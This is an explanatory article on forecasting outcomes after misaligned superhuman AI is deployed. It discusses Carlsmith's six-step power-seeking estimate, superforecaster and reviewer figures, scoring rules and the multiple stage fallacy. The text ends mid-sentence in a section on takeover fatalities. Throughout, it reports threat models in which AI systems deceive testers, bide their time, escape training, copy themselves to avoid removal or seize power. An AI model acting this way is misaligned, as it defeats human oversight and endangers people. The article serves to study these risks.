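# Forecasting what happens after misaligned superhuman AI is deployed: how the probabilities are elicited and compared

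## The five outcomes and what it means to give them probabilities

No one has yet deployed a superhuman AI whose aims differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. Researchers, experienced forecasters and, more recently, language models have estimated the probabilities of what would follow, and their estimates differ enormously. This is partly because they disagree and partly because they were answering different questions. Some estimates are for extinction and others for loss of control, some are conditional on the dangerous system existing and others are not, and the dates vary.

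A 2023 exercise illustrates how much forecasts can depend on the question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an accurate record on short-range forecasting questions). After eight weeks, the median worried participant put 20% on AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic put 0.12%. When the same two groups considered a wider list of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or in human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The two questions differed in both the outcomes they covered and their horizon, the date by which the forecast event must happen.

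### Three terms in the condition

A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this from ordinary failure with the example of a trading program. A program that tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a stock has the right objective, even though its developers did not want the loss. Misaligned behaviour looks competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

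Some writers instead define "misaligned" by its consequences. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an AI system too powerful for humanity to stop counts as misaligned only if its deployment would create conditions in which humans cannot survive. This definition works for some purposes, but not for forecasting, because it puts the chance of extinction given a misaligned system close to 100% before any evidence is considered.

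Superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all the tasks that give people power, such as planning, research and persuasion. Published studies define it differently. Carlsmith requires a system to outperform the best humans at only some of these tasks, but it must also make plans and understand what power over people would do for it. Rosenberg and colleagues used "powerful AI" for systems that exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A less demanding definition also includes earlier systems that are less dangerous on average, so the same person can sensibly give different answers depending on the definition.

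Deployment means putting a system to use where its actions affect the world, inside or outside the company that made it. Carlsmith treats it as a single moment, like a product launch, though he acknowledges that developers often hand over influence gradually. He also describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a training environment and gains real-world influence that nobody decided to give it. A forecaster needs to know whether this counts as deployment, because excluding it removes some of the worst cases from the condition.

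### The outcomes and their thresholds

*Successful shutdown*, the mildest of the five outcomes, means that people switch the system off or withdraw it before it does serious harm. Any threshold for "serious" will do, such as a billion dollars of damage, as long as everyone who answers uses the same one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question, which was whether developers would have to try to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI by 2050, with a minimum cost of $5 million. Because their question covers any attempt, a failed one would also count as a yes, though it would belong further down this list.

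*Contained harm* is damage that exceeds the floor but that people stop before it reaches the threshold for a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls misaligned power-seeking "high-impact" only if it does more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He finds it plausible that humans would contain and correct even quite harmful failures.

The next class is *recoverable catastrophe*. The usual threshold, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. An AI system that killed 700 million people before it was stopped would therefore count as having done "contained" harm. A recoverable catastrophe also requires that humans remain in control afterwards and can rebuild. Whether they can rebuild is harder to establish than the number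 of deaths, because it is a judgement about the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a society's failure to recover by a given date does not show that it never will.

*Permanent disempowerment* is the hardest outcome to define. Humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the term only if humans have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and they note that this could happen gradually, during prosperity and without a disaster. McCaslin and colleagues wrote measurable thresholds for a milder outcome they call administrative disempowerment. It would occur if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for more than a year. Those events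 are local and reversible, and the researchers meant them as warning signs. No comparable thresholds exist for the permanent, worldwide version, and survey respondents interpret "disempowerment" in different ways.

*Extinction* strictly means that no humans are left. The 2022 tournament also counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000. McCaslin and colleagues used the same threshold, asking about a fall below it at any time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. Both definitions would include a case in which 4,000 people survived and later repopulated the Earth, which is odd but probably affects few answers.

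Many studies use the wider term "existential catastrophe", which covers the last two outcomes. It means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He left the thresholds vague on purpose, in a passage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, but a forecasting question needs precise ones. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore counted extinction, plus any collapse in which yearly world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition can be checked in principle, but it leaves out a great deal. If AI systems took over, ran a booming economy and kept eight billion people as comfortable dependants with no say in anything, that would be permanent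 disempowerment but not an existential catastrophe under the numerical definition. Carlsmith was 95% confident that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

Unrecoverable collapse, which is not one of the five outcomes, fits best under permanent disempowerment because the survivors have permanently lost the ability to shape their future.

### Making the list exclusive and complete

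In everyday use these labels overlap. Engineers might switch a system off after it has killed a billion people, which is both a shutdown and a catastrophe. Humans might lose control in one decade and die out in the next. Sienicki and Sienicki say the endpoints in their own similar list can overlap and do not cover every possibility. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of two overlapping labels, the chance that at least one of them happens could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

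The solution is to classify each case by the worst outcome it reaches before the horizon, ranking the five outcomes in the order listed above. A shutdown that follows a billion deaths then counts as a recoverable catastrophe, provided the survivors keep control. This ranking treats a permanent loss of control without any deaths as worse than a billion deaths. That is a convention, and readers can use it for counting even if they reject it as a moral judgement.

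Published questions often use overlapping categories instead, where each includes everything worse. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of 88 superforecasters was 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 0.38% for extinction by the same date. Human extinction would nearly always involve the death of more than 10% of humanity, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Subtracting the second from the first gives about 1.75% for mass death without extinction, which still includes both catastrophes from which people recover and ones that leave them powerless.

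A complete list needs a sixth outcome, in which the misaligned system has done no serious harm by the horizon and is still running. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would make it misbehave in misaligned ways, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will in fact receive does so. A system that is practically but not fully aligned could produce the sixth outcome, because it has bad aims but never meets an input that leads it to act on them. A system that is waiting for a chance to act can look exactly the same. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals might have reason to behave well long after deployment, until open power-seeking is worth the risk. A case counted under the sixth outcome in 2050 could therefore belong under any of the six by 2100.

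Harm that stays below the catastrophe threshold but is never fully stopped counts as contained harm, because no other outcome fits it better.

### Degrees of belief, with and without the condition

A probability that misaligned superhuman AI will cause extinction is a degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who says 20% is as confident of extinction as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of which are red. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic error.

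A conditional probability is the probability of one event, A, assuming that another, B, has happened: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Much confusion in this field comes from comparing a conditional probability ("if such a system is deployed") with an unconditional one ("by 2100, all things considered"). An invented forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone deploys a misaligned superhuman system by 2100. The middle column below shows how she divides her probability among the six cases, assuming that happens. She multiplies each figure by 10% to get the right-hand column.

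| Worst outcome reached by 2100 | If such a system is deployed by 2100 | By 2100, all things considered |
|---|---|---|
| No serious harm, still running | 10% | 1% |
| Successful shutdown | 25% | 2.5% |
| Contained harm | 20% | 2% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 15% | 1.5% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 20% | 2% |
| Extinction | 10% | 1% |
| No such system deployed | – | 90% |

She gives extinction a probability of 10% or 1%, depending on which question she is asked. A newspaper could present her as an alarmist or a moderate depending on which answer it quoted, even though both answers reflect the same beliefs.

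The right-hand column covers extinction by this one route only. A question such as "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" also covers people deliberately misusing AI, so her answer to it should be at least 1% and perhaps more. The time allowed after deployment matters too. If the system is deployed in 2098, the 2100 deadline leaves only two years for it to cause extinction, and a question about the twenty years after deployment would get a different answer.

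In practice, forecasters give different probabilities when the condition changes. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% to human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour) arrives by 2070. Without that condition, their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. AI experts gave medians of 6% with the condition (23 respondents) and 2% without it (21 respondents). The wording about extinction differed slightly between the two questions. The condition was also only that such AI exists, and forecasters who had to assume it was misaligned as well should normally give a higher probability.

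### What coherence requires

A person's probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Coherence is a weak test, since coherent probabilities can still be wildly wrong, but it is useful because we can check it without knowing what will happen.

If outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, their probabilities must sum to 100%. Both columns of the table do, but the right-hand column does so only when it includes the row for no deployment.

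An event cannot be likelier than a broader event that contains it. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so its probability can't be the higher of the two. (A philosopher who thinks that worthy successors could carry on humanity's future might deny that every extinction is existential, and would have to redraw the categories first.)

The probability that something happens by a given date cannot be lower for a later date. The superforecasters' medians for AI extinction are consistent with this rule, rising from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The rule applies to the probability of reaching an outcome or anything worse, but not to the exclusive classes, because cases can move out of them. If a forecaster expects today's contained harms to grow, her probability that contained harm is the *worst* outcome can reasonably be lower for 2100 than for 2050. The rule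 also fails if the condition changes with the date, as it does between "if deployed by 2050" and "if deployed by 2100".

Conditional probabilities, each weighted by the chance of its condition, must average to the unconditional probability. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and considers an event with a 20% chance. The participant would go down to 6.2% if the event happens and up to 29.7% if it doesn't. These answers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Someone whose estimate would rise whether or not the event happens has made a mistake.

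### Calibration and two scores

Comparing forecasts with what happens is a harder test than checking them for coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. If she gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so it can't be used to judge a single one. A forecaster can also be calibrated but unhelpful, for instance if she gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

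Forecasters score better when they are calibrated and when they depart from the average with good reason. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 if the event happens and ln 0.9 = −0.11 if it doesn't.

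Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes an outcome has a 10% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 0% or 20% instead would raise it to 0.10.

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge for tiny probabilities, which are common in this field. For AI extinction by 2030, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% and its AI experts gave 0.02%, a ratio of 200. If extinction occurred by then, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.999998 and 0.9996, but their logarithmic scores would be −13.8 and −8.5, clearly favoring the experts. If it did not occur, both groups would have nearly perfect scores under either rule, so the result would hardly help to choose between them.

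### Medians, means and skewed answers

Studies with many respondents usually report one number for the group, and the choice of number can matter as much as the choice of question. Suppose nine people give these probabilities of extinction: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.7%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean, which is the sum divided by nine, is 10%. Answers about catastrophe are often lopsided in this way, because most people answer near zero, the lowest possible answer, and a few answer much higher. Those few high answers raise the mean but have little effect on the median. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to nearly 14% and the median would still be 1%.

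Neither the median nor the mean is always the better summary. The median describes a typical respondent and is little affected by a few careless or extreme answers. The mean reflects how worried the worried respondents are, which matters if there is a fair chance that they are right.

Medians can also fail to sum to 100% even when every respondent's probabilities do. Suppose three people divide 100% among three exclusive outcomes, the first as 80, 10 and 10, the second as 10, 80 and 10, and the third as 10, 10 and 80. The median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and sum to 100%. A table of median forecasts for the five outcomes may therefore add up to well under 100%, or to more than 100%.

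## Estimates built from a chain of conditional steps

A forecaster who cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly can split the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). In 2021 Carlsmith did this for the risk that AI systems will take power from humans, and more than thirty other people have since estimated the same steps. Comparing their answers lets us separate what people expect to happen before a misaligned system exists from what they expect to happen afterwards.

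### Six premises and their product

The argument consists of six claims about the world by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. The claims concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems.

| Step | Claim | Probability (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
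| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failure | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
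| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the timelines step on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. In the incentives step, the 20% he left for "no" mostly covers the possibility that systems combining planning with strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, because collections of narrow, specialised programs can do the same work. It should not be read as a 20% chance that companies will decline to build such systems out of caution.

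He was least sure about alignment difficulty. He expected full alignment to be very hard, but he could not say how hard practical alignment would be, which covers only the inputs a system actually receives. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and ordinary tests should reveal many problems unless the system is deceiving its testers. But developers might overrate their ability to control a profitable system, or deploy one they have doubts about because a competitor is about to deploy its own.

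If the first three steps hold, people can build systems that are dangerous but tempting to deploy. Carlsmith thought these systems were more likely than not to cause a trillion dollars of damage, because many organisations would be able to deploy them, some more careless than others, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He put 35% on avoiding a failure of that size because he expected smaller failures to give warning first, the systems might have limited abilities or short-term goals, and everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid such a mistake. He was torn on whether the failure would go on to disempower humanity. A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of humans losing control, but he thought the prospects would be dire in a world that had already let things go that far.

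Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the 5% for cases that don't fit the premises. He put little trust in the exact figure. When he entered low and high estimates for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had more general doubts, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell whether he had come to expect powerful systems sooner or to expect worse from them.

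### What the superforecasters made of the same steps

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. Ten superforecasters with expertise in AI and eleven without it answered independently in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their judgments. Everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results, including a spreadsheet of the individual answers, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

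| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 (median) | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

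Between the two rounds, the medians rose for the first three steps and fell for the last three. Discussion may have caused this, but the group also gained members and ChatGPT came out in the meantime, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

All these numbers are rough. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for the earlier reviewers, asked for a "loose sense" of how the reviewer regarded each claim, and the superforecasters completed a very similar survey. Terms such as "strong incentives" and "much harder" have no agreed test. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because they saw two possible meanings of "strategic awareness". Small differences in interpretation could matter a great deal, particularly for the high-impact step.

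### From the first three steps to four outcomes

The superforecasters thought the dangerous situation more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his figures. Combining their medians for these steps with his figures for the remaining ones gives about 10%, twice his total. Their actual total was lower than his because they expected much less harm to follow.

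Three probabilities describe what each side expected to follow if the first three steps happened. F is the chance of a high-impact failure, D is the chance that such a failure leads to disempowerment, and C is the chance that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Together they determine the probabilities of four cases that don't overlap and that cover every outcome.

| Case by 2070, if the first three steps hold | Formula | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
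|---|---|---|---|
| No failure above $1 trillion | 1 − F | 35% | 75% |
| Such a failure, but no permanent disempowerment | F × (1 − D) | 39% | 23.75% |
| Permanent disempowerment that is not an existential catastrophe | F × D × (1 − C) | 1.3% | 0.75% |
| Existential catastrophe | F × D × C | 24.7% | 0.5% |

For existential catastrophe, the two figures differ by a factor of about 50. Some of that difference comes from a disagreement about values. The superforecasters gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that claim as largely a matter of philosophy and saw little reason to defer to them on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the earlier reviewers, gave it 50%, because AI systems that escaped correction might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones. Adding the bottom two rows together leaves out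 this last step and gives the probability of permanent disempowerment, whatever its moral weight. That probability is 26% on Carlsmith's figures and 1.25% on the superforecasters', which is still a difference of a factor of about 20.

This gap remains when the calculation uses each person's answers instead of the medians. In the September 2022 spreadsheet, multiplying each superforecaster's answers for F and D gives results from zero to 21%, with a median of 1.6%. Three of the 21 results are 18% or more, but all are below Carlsmith's 26%.

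The four cases match the report's five outcomes only loosely. The second row covers everything from a trillion dollars of damage to the death of half of humanity, provided people keep control, so it mixes contained harm with recoverable catastrophe. A trillion dollars is small for a global disaster; Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. He also describes a case in which people cannot remove a misaligned system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, and end up sharing power with it. That would belong in the second row in 2070, though he doubts it would be stable. The bottom two rows combine extinction with the permanent disempowerment of people who survive, and the six steps don't distinguish between them.

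### The step that combines deployment with failure

None of the six steps gives the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system. The alignment step covers how hard it is to build aligned systems, and the high-impact step covers whether deployed systems do a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster might give the high-impact step a low probability because she expects developers to test their systems and hold back the dangerous ones, because she expects them to deploy the systems but switch them off at the first sign of trouble, or because she expects the systems to wait until after 2070 to act. All three beliefs increase the 35% or 75% in the top row of the table, but only the last two are about what happens after deployment.

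We can still put limits on the missing number, the chance of a high-impact failure given deployment. Let d be the chance, given the first three steps, that someone deploys a system that would seek power in this way. The missing number is then F/d. Because a failure of this kind requires deployment, d must be between F and 100%, so F/d must also be between F and 100%.

For Carlsmith, d therefore lies between 65% and 100%. If he thought deployment was certain, his chance of permanent disempowerment after deployment would be the 26% already calculated. If he thought every such deployment would lead to a trillion-dollar failure, it would be 40%. The same reasoning gives a range of 1.25% to 5% for the superforecasters' medians. The ranges don't come close to overlapping, so even if Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about whether developers would show restraint, they must also have expected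 different things from a misaligned system once it was in use.

### Why reviewers disagreed about the later steps

Carlsmith said the superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He thought they might differ from him mainly in how much weight they gave to considerations that everyone already knows about. Those weights are harder to argue over, and good forecasters may be better at judging them. He did lower his confidence somewhat. He would have become more worried if their figures had been higher than his, so consistency required him to become a little less worried when they were lower.

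The disagreement is easier to follow among the earlier reviewers, because Carlsmith's collection *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* summarises their objections along with their probabilities. The reviewers include four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), several researchers and forecasters who work on AI risk, and an anonymous software engineer. The table below uses their figures to separate the first three steps from the later ones. It leaves out two reviewers who did not give a usable figure for every step needed.

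| Reviewer | First three steps all hold | Permanent disempowerment, if they do | Stated overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 8% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 3.6% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 52% | 86% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 32% | 40% | 12% |
| Lifland | 44% | 72% | 30% |
| Nanda | 23% | 40% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 22% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 2.4% | 71% | 2% |
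| Anonymous engineer | 36% | 9% | 2% |

Wallace and the engineer both gave 2% overall, but they disagreed about the individual steps. Wallace thought the dangerous situation was very unlikely to arise by 2070 but expected disaster if it did. He suspected that people would have to understand the goals of AI systems quite well before they could build powerful ones. The engineer thought the situation was fairly likely to arise but expected people to deal with it. Wallace is one of the most pessimistic people in the table about what follows the deployment of a misaligned system. His figure for that step is close to Eli Lifland's, although Lifland's overall probability is 15 times as high.

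Much of the disagreement about the later steps concerns whether there will be warnings and how people would respond to them. The engineer expected early failures to prompt corrections and put the probability of a trillion-dollar failure at only 10%, but the probability of disempowerment given such a failure at 90%. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI abilities jumped very suddenly or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. Without either of these, he expected that no single system would dominate and that defenders could use cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo replied, in effect, that a great deal of optimism depends on getting suitable warnings, and that they could fail to come in many ways. He also doubted that governments and companies would respond well to the warnings they got.

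Carlsmith leans towards thinking that problems will emerge gradually. He can imagine AI systems stealing money, then seizing infrastructure, then manipulating people on a large scale, with each incident leading to recalls, new laws or international agreements. He points out that people have restricted useful technologies before, as some countries did with nuclear power after accidents. This way of correcting course works only if the incidents are frightening enough to provoke a response but not too severe to recover from.

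Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the gap between those two conditions is small, because an AI system strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage will soon be strong enough to win. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he argues that what matters is whether a system can defeat everyone else at once, and that good enough thinking would let it do so. Such a system could design molecular machines, earn money anonymously online and hire people to carry out the laboratory work. He also expects the effects of better thinking to arrive suddenly, because machines that are nearly right don't work, so a system that has worked out 90% of how its machines would behave does not get 90% of their effect. If he is correct, the second row of the four-case table is almost empty.

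In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith objected that other technologies improved by degrees. The first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before one could cross an ocean. He found scenarios of sudden victory harder to construct without exotic weapons and unlimited hacking ability, though he thought the quality of reasoning could jump sharply between one size of model and the next. Soares accepted that a partial design could do many impressive things, but he was thinking of a single decisive act, and doing 90% of the work would not achieve 90% of that act. They were arguing about D, the chance that a large failure becomes permanent, and a forecaster's estimate of D should depend heavily on how sudden she expects progress to be.

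### Checking the arithmetic

The superforecasters' final medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the overall probability was 1%. This gap need not violate the rules of probability, because the median of several products generally differs from the product of the medians.

Multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a higher or lower number than the median of each person's product. Suppose three people each estimate two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 50% and 50%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median product is 9%, but the median for each step is 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%. If they instead answer 20% and 100%, 100% and 20%, and 20% and 20%, the median product is 20%, but the medians multiply to only 4%.

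Both kinds of mismatch occur in Good Judgment's data. In September 2022 the product of the medians for the steps was 0.9%, three times the overall median of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product was about a fifth of the overall median. For the same reason, the superforecasters' column in the four-case table shows the combined implications of the median answers, not any actual person's forecast. Averaging each person's own four cases could give different results. Other ways of pooling forecasts also have advantages and faults, which matter most when estimates from several studies must be put on one scale.

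If an individual's overall probability is for all six steps being true, it must equal the product of their answers for the separate steps. In 13 of the 21 rows of the September 2022 spreadsheet, the two figures agree closely or, where the overall answer is only an upper limit, are compatible. In three more rows, they differ by a factor of two or less. Another three rows cannot be tested properly because the answers are missing, ambiguous or averages of two sets.

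In the remaining two rows, the stated overall probability is far higher than the product of the steps. "AI Expert #9" gave 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%, which multiply to 0.4%, but stated 15% overall. "AI Expert #4" gave steps that multiply to 0.007% but stated 5%, about 700 times as much. Expert #4's first four steps multiply to 2.4%, so this forecaster appears to think an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI is twice as likely as a trillion-dollar failure that would have to come before it.

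These two forecasters may have counted catastrophes that don't pass through all six steps, in which case the overall figure can be higher than the product without contradiction. But then nearly all the danger they foresee comes from outside the chain, and we learn very little about their views from it. Even if they didn't count such catastrophes, it would be a mistake to treat the product and the stated figure as two measurements of the same belief. It would be better to ask each forecaster which one they would give up.

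The superforecasters also answered questions that bypassed the chain. Their median probability that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 was 40%. Assuming that it does, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its future potential by 2200 because people lost control of it. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for the six-step question. The extra 130 years could explain the difference. The 40% is harder to reconcile with the 80% they gave to APS systems being feasible by the same year. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he questions whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

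### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think the whole procedure is biased. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". The formula at the start of this section is a theorem, so any error must come from the steps or probabilities people put into it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying conditional steps systematically underestimates the probability of events such as AI takeover, though its author was only about 75% confident that its claims were largely correct.

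The probability of each step should take into account what the earlier steps would reveal. Suppose the world is either careful or careless, with equal probability. In a careful world there is a 10% chance of a large failure and, independently, a 10% chance that people would fail to contain one. In a careless world both chances are 90%. Before anything happens, each chance averages 50%. A large failure would be strong evidence that the world is careless, so the chance of failing to contain it, given that it happened, is 82%. The probability of an uncontained large failure is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%. Multiplying the two averages gives only 25%, because it treats the steps as independent when the same uncertainty about how careful people are affects both.

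People may also avoid calling anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives any step more than 90%, her estimate for the whole event can be at most 59% with five steps and 35% with ten. This ceiling depends on how many steps the questionnaire's author chose, which has nothing to do with AI. Soares used a shorter version that Carlsmith had put in an appendix, with three steps instead of six. He gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because he had not allowed properly for the fallacy.

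Carlsmith anticipated these criticisms in the original report. He answered that cutting an argument down to one or two steps can hide conditions that have to be met, and that some events do require many things to happen. Showing that one method is biased does not show that another is better, since a person who states a single number may be leaving out steps without noticing. He also tried to update on the earlier steps as he went along. Assuming those steps led him to raise the chance of a high-impact failure considerably, and he estimated the chance of disempowerment for a world already in serious trouble.

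He wrote the three-step version to check for the bias. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to about 5%, as do those in the six-premise version. He admitted this was weak evidence, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. A stronger test would give each version to different people who had seen neither.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters about the fallacy, specifically whether multiplying the steps gave a very different result from estimating the same catastrophe in one go, and if so, in which direction. The published spreadsheet allows a rough check. The overall figure differs noticeably from the product in five of the testable rows, and it is higher in four of them. Kokotajlo's stated figure of 65% is also higher than the 44% his steps multiply to. The critics would expect this pattern, but it comes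 from a handful of people, some of whom may have included other kinds of catastrophe in their overall figures. The rows that match are not evidence against the bias, since those forecasters may have found their overall figure by multiplying.

### Many routes to catastrophe, or many conditions for survival

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises also underestimates the risk if some of the premises are unnecessary. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A system might get loose when nobody wanted to deploy it, or one that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. He still thinks the premises capture his main uncertainties, and says he would worry far less, at least for the next fifty years, if one or more of them proved false.

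Soares says in his review that the case for survival should be the one with many conditions, because people have to get several difficult things right and a failure at any of them could be fatal. Lifland also wanted more attention to what winning would require. This is a reasonable challenge to the choice of steps, but reversing the argument doesn't remove the bias. The forecaster who never goes above 90% would now give survival at most 59% if it had five conditions, and so would give catastrophe at least 41%, whatever she knew about AI. Carlsmith did write positive versions of his argument and again got about 95% for avoiding the catastrophe, though he had his earlier answers in mind.

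TFD points out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that arguments from many routes can also exaggerate, because if a person overestimates each route, the errors accumulate and the total comes out too high. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one of them happens is just under 10%, but a forecaster who won't go below 5% for any of them will get at least 40%. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation openly, and instead say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to supply a high number. Experiments on the "unpacking effect" test whether ordinary respondents judge an event more likely when someone lists its parts.

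The dispute about long chains matters less for the outcomes of deployment than for the overall probability. Once we assume the first three steps, only two remain before permanent disempowerment, so a reluctance to give high probabilities has fewer chances to distort the estimate. The superforecasters' lower estimate also can't be explained entirely by a failure to update on the last step. They gave a high-impact failure a 25% chance, so even if they had been certain that it would lead to permanent disempowerment, their estimate for disempowerment would have been 25%, still slightly below Carlsmith's 26%. To match his figure, they would also have to raise their estimate of the chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage.

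## Probabilities stated by individual researchers

Carlsmith's six steps end with humanity permanently disempowered but do not specify how many people survive. A few researchers have estimated survival separately. Many more have given a single probability for the whole danger, and several of those estimates reached a mass audience within days of each other in September 2026.

### Deaths after a takeover

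In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assumes that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, and that there is about a 25% chance of extinction. He warns that the notes are "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that they mostly honour. His definition of death includes altering someone's mind without consent so much that they become a very different person, and copying someone's mind into a computer if they would object. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years of it. He imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, though extinction could take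 much longer.

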